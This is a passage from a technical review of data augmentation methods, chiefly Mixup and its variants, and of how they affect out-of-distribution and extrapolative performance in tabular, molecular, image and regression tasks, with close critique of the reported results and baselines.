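*Towards Domain-Agnostic Contrastive Learning* (Verma, Luong and colleagues, 2021) fills this gap with Mixup. The method, DACL, takes two copies of an example, mixes a small share of a different random example into each, and treats the results as a pair. The encoder has to recognise the original example in both. On data without known structure, this worked better than adding random noise. On ImageNet, mixing alone did much worse than the usual crops and colour changes, so knowing that the data are images still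 helped a great deal.

In *i-Mix*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2021) mix the labels as well as the inputs. Since there are no classes, they treat each example in a batch as its own class. If an input is 70% example 3 and 30% example 8, the encoder has to match it to both in those proportions. They found improvements for images, speech and tabular data.

SAINT, a network for tables by Somepalli, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), combines both ways of mixing. It first replaces some cells of a row with the cells of another row, as CutMix does with pixels. It then turns every cell into a vector and averages these vectors with those of another row, which works for categories as well as quantities. Before training on labels, the network learns to match each altered row to its original and to restore the original values. Swapping cells can produce impossible rows, such as a pregnant man, but at this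 stage the rows have no labels that could be wrong.

SAINT beat boosted trees on average in its own tests. Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022) included it in a broader comparison on medium-sized tables in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on typical tabular data?*, and the trees did better. One of their explanations is that networks tend to learn smooth functions, while tables often require functions that change abruptly, for example at an age limit. Mixup strengthens that tendency because it trains networks to change their outputs gradually between examples.

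None of these methods was designed to predict far from the observed rows.

### EXPLOR

EXPLOR, the drug-screening method that labels outward-moved points with an ensemble, was. Qu, Tropsha and colleagues (2024), in *EMOE*, described an early version of it under that name. The compounds most worth discovering often differ from those that chemists have already measured, so a model that declines to judge unfamiliar compounds is of little use. The method needs only vectors and labels, and works as follows:

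1. Describe each molecule by a fingerprint, a list of 1,024 zeros and ones that record which small fragments it contains. Compress this to 128 numbers with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the data vary most.
2. Train 1,024 boosted-tree models, the labellers, each on a random subset of the molecules and of the columns.
3. Make expanded examples by multiplying latent vectors by a random factor.
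4. Let every labeller predict the label of every observed and expanded example.
5. Train one network with 1,024 outputs, called heads, each of which copies one labeller.
6. For a new molecule, average the predictions of all the heads and all the labellers.

#### How far the examples move

With a latent vector $z$ measured from the mean of the data, the expanded vector is

$$z'=(1+|\varepsilon|)\,z,\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

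The factor is never below 1, averages 1.8, and exceeds 2 in about a third of the draws. Overall, the expansion multiplies the covariance of the data by 3.6, whereas Mixup shrinks it.

PCA is linear, so each expanded example lies on the straight line from the average fingerprint through the compressed version of a real one. If a tenth of the molecules contain some fragment, expanding by a factor of 1.8 changes that fragment's column from 1 to 1.72 for a molecule that has it and from 0 to −0.08 for one that doesn't, ignoring what the compression loses. No molecule has such a fingerprint. The expanded examples can still influence predictions for real molecules, as Mixup's averages do, but they don't give the network any new chemical information.

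*Robust Molecular Property Prediction via Densifying Scarce Labeled Data* (2025) uses unlabelled compounds to interpolate between familiar and unfamiliar ones, so its artificial examples at least lie between real molecules. EXPLOR, by contrast, uses no data from the region where it will make predictions.

The early version also tries to identify directions in which extrapolation is safe. It picks a direction and sets aside the training examples that lie farthest along it. It then fits a simple model, such as logistic regression, to the rest and tests it on the examples it set aside. After many trials, it expands only the examples from the directions where the simple model did best. This is a sensible check on the labels, but a trend that holds up to the edge of the data may not continue beyond it.

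#### What the network learns

Write $g_k(x)$ for the prediction of labeller *k*, $h_k(x)$ for the matching head and *K* for the number of labellers. For a set of inputs *S*, the matching loss is

$$L_{\text{match}}(S)=\frac{1}{|S|\,K}\sum_{x\in S}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ell\big(h_k(x),g_k(x)\big)$$

and the full loss in the early version is

$$L=L_{\text{mean}}(D)+L_{\text{match}}(D)+\lambda\,L_{\text{match}}(E)$$

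where *D* contains the observed inputs, *E* the expanded ones, and λ is 0.5. $L_{\text{mean}}$ is the average gap between the mean of the heads and the mean of the labellers. The observed labels don't appear anywhere in this formula. They reach the network only through the labellers.

Qu and colleagues explain why copying might help by splitting the expected loss on shifted data into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{CE}(y,f(x))\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{CE}(y,\bar f(x))\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\bar f(x),f(x))\big]$$

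CE is the cross-entropy loss, and KL measures how far one probability is from another. $\bar f$ is the average of models trained on many datasets drawn from the same distribution. The labellers, trained on different subsets, stand in for those models, so a network that agrees with them should be closer to $\bar f$, which reduces the second part. The first part is the error that all such models share, and copying the labellers doesn't reduce it. In the two worlds that differ only beyond *x* = 1, this shared error is the only problem. The argument extends the case for ensembling to points outside the support.

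The type of labeller also matters. A decision tree's predictions are constant far enough beyond the data, so a network trained on expanded examples labelled by a tree learns to level off, whereas it would otherwise tend to continue in a straight line. This may be useful for a classifier, because a score that keeps rising gives the strangest molecules the most confident predictions, and a chemist who tests the highest-scoring molecules first will start with those.

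### How the tests create unfamiliar data

Qu and colleagues used three designs, always with a single training set and no examples from the shifted data.

In the first, the test molecules have scaffolds (rings and the links between them) that no training molecule has. The four datasets concern hERG, a channel in heart cells that a drug should not block; toxicity to a line of lung cells; an enzyme that breaks down drugs; and the Ames test for mutations.

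The second design sorts the molecules in three datasets from DrugOOD, a drug discovery benchmark, by number of atoms. The training set contains the smaller molecules, and the validation and test sets contain larger ones.

The third uses four tables from TableShift, a benchmark by Gardner, Popovic and Schmidt (2023). The tasks are to predict high levels of lead in children's blood, where the test cases differ from the training cases in poverty; the repayment of home-equity loans, where they differ in credit risk; the readmission of diabetic patients to hospital, where they differ in source of admission; and sepsis, where they differ in length of stay.

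A molecule with a new scaffold can still lie within the support of the training data. The fingerprint records fragments that reach only two bonds from an atom, so a new arrangement of rings can consist largely of familiar fragments. Similarly, most of the magnesium compounds in the study by Li, Rubungo and colleagues fell in regions that the training data covered. The DrugOOD design probably suits the expansion better, because larger molecules tend to contain more fragments, which gives their fingerprint vectors larger norms.

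### Where the gain on hERG comes from

The main measure follows a ranked list of molecules, starting from the most confident prediction. Precision is the share of molecules so far that really have the property, and recall is the share of all such molecules found so far. Averaging the precision while recall is below 0.2 rewards a model for being right at the top of the list, which is the part that a laboratory would test. AUROC looks at the whole list. It is the probability that a random molecule with the property ranks above a random one without it, so guessing scores 50. On hERG the results, in percent, were:

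| Method | Precision at recall below 0.2 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.6 | 73.6 |
| Mixup | 82.3 | 74.0 |
| Tree ensemble alone | 94.4 | 74.7 |
| EXPLOR | 94.7 | 76.0 |

EXPLOR's precision is 9.1 points higher than ERM's, and the tree ensemble, which was not trained on expanded examples, accounts for 8.9 of those points. The remaining 0.2 points are within the reported uncertainty of EXPLOR's figure (0.3 points). On AUROC, EXPLOR's gain over the trees is clearer, at 1.2 points, but its lead over Mixup is 2 points, compared with 12 on precision.

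On the other three scaffold datasets, EXPLOR's precision was 0.65, 1.37 and 0.61 points higher than that of the trees. These gains are small but mostly larger than the uncertainty, so something in steps 3 to 6 seems to help, though not necessarily the expansion. EXPLOR averages the predictions of the tree ensemble and a network, and averaging two different kinds of model often works better than using either alone. A network that copies 1,024 labellers on only the observed molecules might do just as well.

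Running EXPLOR with λ set to 0 would settle this. Neither the early version of the paper nor the latest one reports that run, although training the network takes at most about half an hour.

The variations that Qu and colleagues did try all kept the expanded examples. Copying each labeller separately improved on the trees by 1.1 points on average. A network with one output that copied only the labellers' mean gained 0.6, and one with many outputs that copied the mean gained 0.25, so giving each labeller its own output evidently matters. Shrinking both hidden layers from 512 units to 32 lowered performance by 0.8 points, compared with 4.4 for a network trained by ERM, which suggests that copying many labellers is a good regulariser.

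Changing the labellers gave these averages over the scaffold datasets from ChEMBL, a public database of drug-like molecules:

| Labellers | Alone | With EXPLOR |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 95.9 | 96.6 |
| Random forests | 95.7 | 96.2 |
| Single decision trees | 92.2 | 94.2 |
| D-BAT networks | 91.6 | 93.8 |

D-BAT trains networks to disagree with one another away from the training data. EXPLOR helped most with the weaker labellers, but boosted trees without EXPLOR still beat the D-BAT networks with EXPLOR. For screening molecules, choosing a good ensemble helped more than adding the expansion.

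The results of two competing methods are weak evidence about scaling on its own. To make these methods work on plain vectors, Qu and colleagues used EXPLOR's expansion in NCDG and random scaling in both directions in FixMatch. On hERG, NCDG had a precision of 78.3% and FixMatch 79.7%, both lower than ERM. Both methods differ from EXPLOR in other ways, so this doesn't show that expansion is useless, but scaled vectors weren't enough for either method to match ERM on hERG.

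### Where EXPLOR loses

On core EC50, the hardest DrugOOD test, the precision of the tree ensemble that supplied the pseudo-labels fell from 97.8% on the validation molecules to 68.5% on the test molecules, and EXPLOR's fell from 98.7% to 69.0%. ERM reached 72.9%, and AdvStyle, which alters training examples to make them harder, reached 84.5%. This is the usual risk with pseudo-labels, since the network also learns the trees' errors.

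EXPLOR also had lower precision than ordinary training (ERM) on hospital readmission, at 67.6% against 84.4%. The trees that supplied its labels reached 58.3% alone, so EXPLOR improved on them by nine points, far more than on any other dataset. The shift in this dataset is in where patients were admitted from, which is a category, and moving vectors away from the mean doesn't produce patients from a new source.

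On all four TableShift datasets, AUROC was:

| Dataset | ERM | Mixup | Tree ensemble alone | EXPLOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead in children's blood | 78.4 | 50.0 | 84.9 | 88.0 |
| Home-equity loans | 73.7 | 78.7 | 83.5 | 83.1 |
| Hospital readmission | 67.1 | 63.4 | 63.2 | 63.7 |
| Sepsis | 62.8 | 56.8 | 62.5 | 61.4 |

Of these methods, EXPLOR was best on one dataset, the trees on one and ERM on two.

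### Some baselines look broken

Mixup's score on the lead data is exactly 50.00 on every measure, with no variation between runs. A constant AUROC of 50.00 almost certainly means that the model gave every child the same score, so this is a failed training run and not evidence about mixing.

The same dataset exposes a problem with the main measure. SAM, a method that looks for parameters whose small changes hardly affect the loss, also has an AUROC of exactly 50.00 there, yet its precision at recall below 0.2 is 95.00%. If all children get the same score and half of them have high lead levels, the true precision is 50% throughout. But some software starts the curve at a precision of 1 and draws a straight line down to 0.5. The average precision up to a recall of τ is then

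$$1-\frac{\tau}{4}$$

which gives 97.5%, 95%, 92.5% and 75% for τ = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 1. These are precisely the figures reported for SAM. A model that can't tell any two children apart thus comes within three points of EXPLOR's 97.9%, while Mixup, with the same lack of skill, gets 50%. EXPLOR's AUROC of 88.0 shows that its own result on this dataset isn't an artefact of this kind.

ERM's figures for lead are also inconsistent. Its precision averaged over all levels of recall is 23.6%, but with half of the children in each class, a model with an AUROC of 78.4 would average at least 62%. ERM was probably tested on a set with far fewer positive cases, in which case its precision can't be compared with that of the others. AUROC is the safer guide here because it doesn't depend on the class balance.

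Mixup's two average precision figures for hospital readmission can't both be right. They are 47.18% for recall below 0.3 and 14.15% over the whole range. Since 0.3 × 47.18 = 14.15, recall above 0.3 must have contributed nothing to the second figure. But precision can't be zero once a model has found a positive case, so the calculation seems to have left out the part of the curve above 0.3 recall.

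On DrugOOD, the average precision of Mixup hardly changes with the recall cut-off. On one validation set, it is 85.39% for recall below 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. This suggests that a large group of molecules shared the highest score, so the model didn't rank them against each other. Such extreme confidence would be odd, because Mixup normally makes networks less confident.

The ERM baseline also differs from the Mixup baseline in more than the mixing. It has 1,024 heads and uses a moving average of its parameters during training, which can improve accuracy by itself. This difference alone could account for Mixup's 3.3-point deficit on hERG. A fair test of interpolation against expansion would train the network from step 5 on the same labellers' predictions, once at mixed vectors and once at scaled ones.

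The early version of the paper also tested the methods on photographs and drawings of animals, where their results were close. For telling dogs from elephants, precision at recall of at most 0.2 was 61.9% for the full method, 60.4% for the trees and 56.5% for Mixup, though Mixup's figure had a standard deviation of 6.7 points.

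## Does mixing help classifiers when the test data come from a different distribution?

EXPLOR's Mixup baselines were too unreliable to settle this, but researchers have tested mixing on many other datasets whose test data differ from the training data. Only some of these differences take the test points outside the training support:

| Kind of shift | Example | Outside the support? |
|---|---|---|
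| Corrupted inputs | Clean photographs in training, noisy or blurred ones in testing | Yes, if the corruption is strong |
| New domains | Photographs in training, drawings in testing | Usually for drawings, less clearly for scans from another hospital |
| Changed proportions | A group that is rare in training counts as much as the others in testing | No |
| Unseen classes | House numbers shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles | Yes, and none of the available answers is right |

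Gains under changed proportions can be very large, but they aren't genuine extrapolation, because the training set already contains examples of every group.

### New domains

The standard test of how well models perform on new domains is DomainBed, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) introduced in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. It contains seven image datasets, each divided into domains, such as photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. The procedure trains on all domains but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for every domain. Each method gets 20 random settings of its hyperparameters (choices such as the learning rate). Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran the whole study three times, which meant training 58,000 models. They describe their version of Mixup as mixing examples from random pairs of domains.

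These are the accuracies when held-back images from the training domains decide which settings to use:

| Dataset | What changes between domains | ERM | Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | link between colour and label | 51.5% | 52.1% |
| Rotated MNIST | angle | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| VLCS | source of the photographs | 77.5% | 77.4% |
| PACS | style | 85.5% | 84.6% |
| Office-Home | style and setting | 66.5% | 68.1% |
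| Terra Incognita | location of a wildlife camera | 46.1% | 47.9% |
| DomainNet | style | 40.9% | 39.2% |
| Average | | 66.6% | 66.7% |

None of the 13 alternatives to ERM beat its average by more than one point, and none of the improvements was statistically significant. Mixup's average combines a gain of 1.6 points on Office-Home with a loss of 1.7 on DomainNet, and both differences are several times their standard errors.

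A larger network helped much more than Mixup. On the five datasets without handwritten digits, replacing ResNet-18 with ResNet-50 raised ERM's accuracy by 5.3 points on average, while Mixup added 0.1. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* concludes that better accuracy on familiar data is a dominant reason for better accuracy on new domains.

Newer comparisons also give mixed results. *Towards Universal Wasserstein Barycenters through Flow Matching* (2026) proposes a method that generates examples between the training domains. In one test, mixing across domains came a close second to that method. In another, mixing was the only method that didn't beat ERM by more than the variation between runs. GOOD's *Leaderboard* ranks methods for graph data, including molecules tested for activity against HIV. When the test molecules had new scaffolds, Mixup scored 70.7 and ERM 69.6, with standard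 deviations of about two points. When the link between scaffold and label changed instead, Mixup scored 71.9 and ERM 72.5.

*High-Rate Mixout* (2025) follows DomainBed's procedure and uses stronger baselines, which combine 18 trained models by averaging either their predictions or their parameters. Both outperform ERM without using artificial examples.

### Corrupted images

Mixup does better on corrupted images. In *RegMixup*, Pinto, Yang and colleagues (2022) tested it on CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, at five strengths each, to the CIFAR-10 test images. They also used CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2, two newer collections of similar photographs.

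Their own method, RegMixup, adds the Mixup loss to the ordinary loss instead of replacing it:

$$\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)+\eta\,\ell\big(f(\tilde{x}_i),\tilde{y}_i\big)$$

Here $\tilde{x}_i$ and $\tilde{y}_i$ are the mixed input and label, and η is usually 1. The network always trains on real images as well, so it tolerates much stronger mixing. The best α was 10 or 20, which makes most mixtures nearly even.

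One network trained on CIFAR-10 had these accuracies:

| Test images | ERM | Mixup | RegMixup | AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.1% | 97.0% | 97.5% | 96.4% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 90.7% | 91.3% | 92.8% | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 84.8% | 86.6% | 88.1% | 85.9% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 76.6% | 81.7% | 83.1% | 90.0% |

Mixup removed a similar share of ERM's errors on ordinary images (23%) and corrupted ones (22%). It gained more points on corrupted images (5.1, compared with 0.9 on ordinary ones) because ERM made about six times as many errors on them. The larger gain may therefore reflect a network that is better at the task in general, rather than a special benefit outside the support of the training data.

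AugMix, by contrast, distorts each training image in several random ways and trains the network to give consistent predictions for the different versions. It removed only 7% of the errors on ordinary images but 57% of those on corrupted ones. A better fit inside the support of the training data can hardly explain the larger reduction. Pinto and colleagues suspect that AugMix's distortions, though not the same as those in the test, are similar enough to help. On the newer photographs, where that similarity does not help, RegMixup did better than AugMix.

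On ImageNet, there is some evidence that Mixup does more than improve fit. It added 0.6 points on ordinary photographs, 1.6 on sketches and 2.6 on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, toys and other renditions of objects. However, it added almost nothing on a newer collection of ordinary photographs. The gains on renditions and sketches also contrast with the loss on DomainNet. DomainBed's networks had already trained on ImageNet with other augmentation before any mixing began, which may have left less for Mixup to add.

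#### When training goes on too long

The experiments in *Over-training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization* measured accuracy on familiar and noisy images separately. When a ResNet-18 was trained on CIFAR-10 with Mixup and no other augmentation, its test accuracy began to fall after about 200 passes through the data, which didn't happen with standard training (ERM). Cropping and flipping the images delayed the decline, and smaller training sets made it start earlier.

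The explanation is that mixed labels are often slightly wrong, and not only in cases of manifold intrusion. Suppose a parameter starts 1 below its correct value, while the mixed labels fit best at 0.2 above it. During training, its distance from the correct value at time *t* is

$$0.2-1.2\,e^{-kt}$$

where *k* is the speed of learning. The parameter passes through the correct value on its way to the wrong one, so stopping early gives a better result than finishing. A real network has many parameters that learn at different speeds, but the theory for a simple regression model has the same two parts, one that shrinks as the network learns the true pattern and one that grows as it fits the errors in the labels.

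As training continued, accuracy also fell on CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2, but it kept rising on images with the strongest Gaussian noise. A better fit inside the support can't explain that rise, since accuracy there was falling. However, the researchers ran this test only on networks trained with Mixup, so the improvement may have come from longer training rather than from mixing.

### Unseen classes and confidence

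When an image belongs to none of the known classes, the best a classifier can do is to be unsure. Pinto and colleagues measured uncertainty by the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which is high when they are spread over many classes. They then calculated AUROC, which here measures how reliably images from an unfamiliar dataset rank as more uncertain than CIFAR-10 images:

| Unfamiliar images | ERM | Mixup | RegMixup |
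|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 88.6 | 83.2 | 89.6 |
| House numbers | 96.0 | 87.5 | 96.7 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 86.4 | 84.0 | 90.2 |

In all three cases, Mixup made the network worse at telling unfamiliar images from familiar ones, although it improved accuracy on corrupted images. Pinto and colleagues attribute this to the network being highly uncertain about nearly all images, because it hardly ever trains on an unmixed one. RegMixup trains the network to make confident predictions on unmixed images and uncertain predictions on equal blends of two, which stand in for unfamiliar images.

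Earlier work by Thulasidasan and others had found that Mixup improves *calibration*, the match between confidence and accuracy. For example, when a well-calibrated classifier is 80% confident, it is right 80% of the time. The two findings are compatible, because a network can be well calibrated on familiar data and still fail to detect inputs outside the support. Ordinary networks tend to be overconfident, so lowering their confidence can improve calibration, though lowering it too much makes them underconfident. AUROC depends only on how the images rank by uncertainty, so it would have stayed the same if Mixup had lowered all confidence levels without changing their order. Mixup must therefore also have narrowed the difference in uncertainty between familiar and unfamiliar images.

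### Choosing which examples to mix

Ordinary Mixup pairs examples at random. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation*, argued that the right pairs can stop a classifier from relying on misleading clues. Their method, LISA, has two ways of choosing a partner:

- **Same label, different domain.** Mixing a red 3 with a green 3 blurs the colour but leaves the label unchanged, so colour becomes less useful for predicting it.
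- **Same domain, different label.** Mixing a red 3 with a red 8 changes the label while the colour stays red, so the network has to use the shape.

Yao and colleagues tested LISA on four datasets with changed proportions. In the training images of coloured digits, for example, 80% of each class had the same colour. The measure is accuracy on the worst-classified group, where a group is a combination of label and domain:

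| Method | Coloured digits | Birds | Faces | Online comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.0% | 63.7% | 47.8% | 56.0% |
| Mixup | 3.1% | 56.2% | 46.4% | 67.2% |
| More weight on rare groups, no mixing | 66.0% | 88.0% | 83.3% | 69.2% |
| Mixup and more weight on rare groups | 71.8% | 85.6% | 88.0% | 66.1% |
| LISA | 73.3% | 89.2% | 89.3% | 72.6% |

Giving more weight to rare groups, without mixing, achieved 80% to 95% of LISA's gain over ERM. The reweighted alternatives included one that mixed only within groups, and LISA still beat the best of them by 1.2 to 3.3 points.

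On five further datasets, the test examples came from new domains, such as another hospital or other reviewers. LISA beat ERM on all five, by 0.9 to 6.8 points, while Random Mixup ranged from 3.4 points below ERM to 1.4 above it. LISA's largest gain was in detecting tumours in tissue from a new hospital, where it reached 77.1% and ERM reached 70.3%. However, results on that dataset varied by more than six points between runs.

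For three of the five, Yao and colleagues matched partners by label and ignored the domain. This leaves the class proportions unchanged, so rebalancing can't explain those gains.

Another experiment with LISA varied the distance between training and test images in a dataset of objects against different backgrounds. LISA reached 81.3% accuracy and ERM 80.1% at the smallest distance, compared with 37.5% and 33.2% at the largest. The gain grew from 1.2 to 4.3 points as the shift increased, as one would expect if LISA makes a network rely less on the background. For this dataset, though, LISA mixed images from different domains, which can change how often each background appears in training.

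### How much of the gain comes from mixing?

Teney and colleagues tested that possibility with a control that keeps the selected pairs but doesn't mix them. The control drops half of the examples at random to keep the batch size the same. Any improvement it shows over ERM must come from resampling, and any further improvement when the pairs are mixed must come from mixing.

They also worked out how much a rule such as "different class" rebalances the data. Suppose there are *C* classes and a partner is equally likely to come from any class other than the example's own. If a class makes up a share *p* of the data, its share among the partners is

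$$\frac{1-p}{C-1}$$

Combining the examples with their partners leaves a fraction

$$\frac{C-2}{2(C-1)}$$

of the original distance between *p* and an equal share. That is zero with two classes, but with 172 classes about half of the imbalance remains.

Teney and colleagues ran every method in the same code, nine times on each of five datasets that had previously shown gains from selective mixing. They had found problems in existing code, including unexplained constants in LISA's, that they couldn't clear up with its authors. Their results were:

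| Dataset | Random Mixup compared with ERM | What mixing adds to resampling |
|---|---|---|
| Birds with misleading backgrounds | worse | nothing, for the best method |
| Yearbook portraits from later decades | slightly worse | a gain, if both portraits are of the same class |
| Titles of later research papers | clearly better | a similar gain for every way of choosing pairs |
| Online comments | – | a loss, for the best way of choosing pairs |
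| Later hospital records | slightly better | a small gain, almost none after balancing the classes |

Mixing itself helped on three of the five datasets. On the yearbook portraits, the best result came from both resampling to balance the classes and mixing only within each class.

The paper titles provide the best evidence that mixing does more than improve the fit. Networks trained on mixed pairs were much less accurate than those trained on unmixed pairs on titles from the training period, but more accurate on later titles. A better fit would have raised accuracy on titles from the training period. It is less clear whether the later titles lie outside the support of the training data, since most of the measured shift was in how common each subject was.

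Resampling helps only if the test data are more balanced than the training data, as they happened to be in all five datasets. When Teney and colleagues swapped the training and test periods of the yearbook portraits, the training classes became more balanced than the test classes, and the methods that had helped before now hurt performance. The part of the gain that comes from resampling is therefore unreliable unless one can predict the direction of the shift.

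The experiments covered only the basic form of selective mixing. Several related methods also change the loss, so resampling may explain less of their gains.

### Extrapolating losses instead of inputs

Affine combinations can also be useful without creating any new inputs. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, combine the losses that a model has on different training domains. If $R_e$ is the average loss on domain *e* and there are *m* domains, their method minimises the worst combination whose weights add up to 1 and are all at least $\lambda_{\min}$:

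$$\max_{\lambda}\sum_{e}\lambda_eR_e=(1-m\lambda_{\min})\max_eR_e+\lambda_{\min}\sum_eR_e$$

With $\lambda_{\min}=0$, the combination is convex and the method minimises the loss on the worst training domain. A negative $\lambda_{\min}$ also covers larger shifts in the direction in which the training domains already differ.

Suppose one classifier uses colour to identify digits and has an error rate of 10% in one training domain and 20% in another. A second classifier uses shape and has an error rate of 25% in every domain. ERM selects the colour classifier because its average error is only 15%. Minimising the worst domain's error also selects it, since 20% is below 25%. But if the first domain's error is given a weight of −1 and the second's a weight of 2, the colour classifier's combined error is 2 × 20% − 10% = 30%, while the shape classifier's is still 25%. A new domain in which the link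 between colour and label reverses, so that the colour classifier is wrong in 90% of cases, corresponds to weights of −7 and 8.

The simpler version that later studies usually test, V-REx, penalises the variance of the losses across domains.

This method creates no artificial examples, so it avoids the problem of labelling them. But it can extrapolate only the proportions of the data, because combining domains just changes how much weight each kind of input gets. An image unlike anything in any training domain has a weight of zero in every combination, so the method does not directly constrain the prediction for that image.

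In DomainBed, V-REx averaged 65.6%, a point below ERM. One reason is how the hyperparameters were chosen. On the coloured digits, the kind of problem V-REx was meant for, choosing them by accuracy on the training domains favours models that rely on colour, which undoes the method's effect. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose them this way, V-REx reached 51.8% and ERM 51.5%. When they used accuracy on the test domain instead, which nobody could do in practice, V-REx reached 67.0% and ERM 57.8%.

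V-REx did better in Yao and colleagues' tests with changed proportions. It beat ERM on the worst group in all four datasets, by 9 to 70 points, but simply giving rare groups more weight worked better on the bird and comment datasets.

V-REx did much worse than ERM on some new domains. In classifying images of cells from new experimental batches, its accuracy was 7.5%, compared with 29.9% for ERM. This may be because V-REx tries to make the losses equal across training domains. Krueger and colleagues had warned that if some domains are inherently harder than others, the only way to do this may be to do badly on all of them.

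## Can augmentation help a model predict values outside the range it was trained on?

A classifier is right as long as the input is on the correct side of a boundary, so it can do well far from its training data without having learned much about that region. Regression, which predicts quantities, is a stricter test. The training range can be found from the data, so researchers can choose test cases beyond it and measure how far off the predictions are.

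The range can refer to the inputs or the labels. The two are equivalent for a relation that always rises, such as $y=x^3$, but a molecule with a record property value may have an ordinary structure. Interpolation never produces mixed labels above the largest observed one, so if it improves predictions outside the range, it does so indirectly, because fitting the mixtures changes the learned function there.

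### A cubic beyond its training range

In *Mixup Regularization*, El-Laham, Dalmasso and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to predict the cube of a number. They drew 100 training inputs at random between −4 and 4 and labelled each with its cube plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 3. They then tested the networks on inputs between 4 and 6, where the true values run from 64 to 216.

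A network that learned the curve perfectly up to *x* = 4 and then continued in a straight line, as ReLU networks tend to, would follow $48x-128$. It would predict 160 at *x* = 6 instead of 216, and its root-mean-square error over the test range would be about 24, eight times the noise.

The networks in the experiment predict a normal distribution for each input, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. El-Laham and colleagues therefore scored them in two ways. One is the squared error of the mean. The other is the negative log-likelihood, which also depends on how much uncertainty the network admits:

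$$-\ln p(y)=\tfrac12\ln(2\pi\sigma^2)+\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

Lower is better for both prediction error and negative log-likelihood, but the two can rank predictions differently. If the true value is 216, a prediction of 170 with σ = 3 has a Gaussian negative log-likelihood of about 120. A prediction of 160 with σ = 30 is farther off, but its negative log-likelihood is only about 6.

Averaged over ten runs, mixup had a lower squared error than ERM but a much higher negative log-likelihood. One variant of mixup mixed examples at the first hidden layer, another mixed each example only with its five nearest neighbours, and a third did both. On average, these variants matched ERM on both measures, but their results varied much more from run to run. El-Laham and colleagues conclude that the variants make extrapolation more variable without improving it.

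Mixup's labels are unlikely to explain its lower squared error. The curve has a slope of 48 at *x* = 4, and every line from there to another training example is less steep. The line to an example at *x* = 0, for instance, has a slope of 16. Mixed labels just below *x* = 4 are therefore too high, and a network that fits them will have too shallow a slope at the edge of the data, which should make its predictions between 4 and 6 worse. The improvement may instead come from regularisation, since an ordinary network has to learn the slope near the edge from only a few noisy examples.

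The overconfidence is easier to explain. At *x* = 0, mixing the examples at −2 and 4 gives the label 16, while mixing those at −4 and 2 gives −16. Close to *x* = 4, all the mixed labels are close to 64. Mixed labels therefore vary widely in the middle of the range and hardly at all at its ends. A network that continues this pattern will predict the least uncertainty outside the range, where it has no training data. El-Laham and colleagues observed that Mixup and latent mixing did reduce the predicted uncertainty there.

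#### Mixing distributions

Their own method, ProbMix, passes the two inputs through the network separately and mixes the two predicted distributions:

$$\tilde p(y)\propto p_i(y)^{\lambda}\,p_j(y)^{1-\lambda}$$

Mixing two normal distributions this way gives another normal distribution, with more weight on the more certain prediction. For example, an even mixture of a prediction of 10 (σ = 1) and one of 20 (σ = 3) has a mean of 11, whereas their simple average is 15.

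On the cubic, ProbMix did badly when it combined distant examples. Restricting it to near neighbours gave much better uncertainty estimates, although the mean prediction still missed the curve. A latent version, M-ProbMix, did best on both measures. Its encoder maps each input to a narrow Gaussian distribution over latent vectors instead of a single vector. The method mixes two of these distributions and draws a vector from the mixture, and the rest of the network predicts the label from that vector.

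El-Laham and colleagues prove that this reduces to ordinary latent mixing if all the clouds have the same size and the network passes on only their centres. The advantage must then come from the learned sizes or the random draws, which might help without any mixing. The comparison doesn't include a network with clouds and no mixing, but it covers values of α from 0.01 to 1. At α = 0.01 there is almost no mixing, because about 95% of the sampled mixing weights put more than 99% of the weight on one of the two examples. If M-ProbMix is still clearly ahead there, mixing can't be the main reason.

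There is broader evidence that augmentation improves uncertainty estimates inside the training range. Some version of ProbMix had the best negative log-likelihood on seven of eight standard tabular datasets with randomly chosen test rows. Plain Mixup had a lower error than ERM on four of the eight and a higher error on the rest.

### Choosing partners for quantities

Mixing only similar examples makes the labels more accurate. On the cubic, the line from 4 to a partner at 3.8 has a slope of 45.6, close to the curve's true slope of 48 at 4. But mixtures of close neighbours add little new information, which may be why the local variants did no better than ERM outside the training range. Three regression methods choose partners more carefully.

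#### C-Mixup

C-Mixup judges similarity by the labels. For an example with label $y_i$, it picks a partner with a probability proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{(y_i-y_j)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where σ sets how close the labels have to be. A very large σ gives ordinary Mixup, and a very small one gives nearly ERM.

Distances between images can be a poor guide to which examples to mix. *C-Mixup* illustrates this with pictures of an object at different angles, where the task is to predict the angle. Two pairs of pictures were almost equally far apart in pixels, but only one pair gave a sensible mixture. In experiments on exchange rates and on how strongly drugs bind to proteins, mixing examples with similar labels worked better than mixing those with similar inputs or latent vectors. The theory behind the method assumes that the label always rises with some underlying quantity, which rules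 out relations such as $y=x^2$.

The following tests used data like the training data. The figures are root-mean-square errors, comparable only within a row:

| Prediction task | ERM | Mixup | C-Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise from aerofoils | 2.90 | 3.73 | 2.72 |
| Nitrogen dioxide in the air | 0.537 | 0.528 | 0.509 |
| Exchange rates | 0.0236 | 0.0239 | 0.0203 |
| Electricity use | 0.0581 | 0.0585 | 0.0570 |
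| Heart function from ultrasound videos | 5.40 | 5.39 | 5.18 |

Plain Mixup was worse than ERM on three of the five tasks, including the aerofoil task, where it was 29% worse. C-Mixup was better than ERM on all five, by 2% to 14%.

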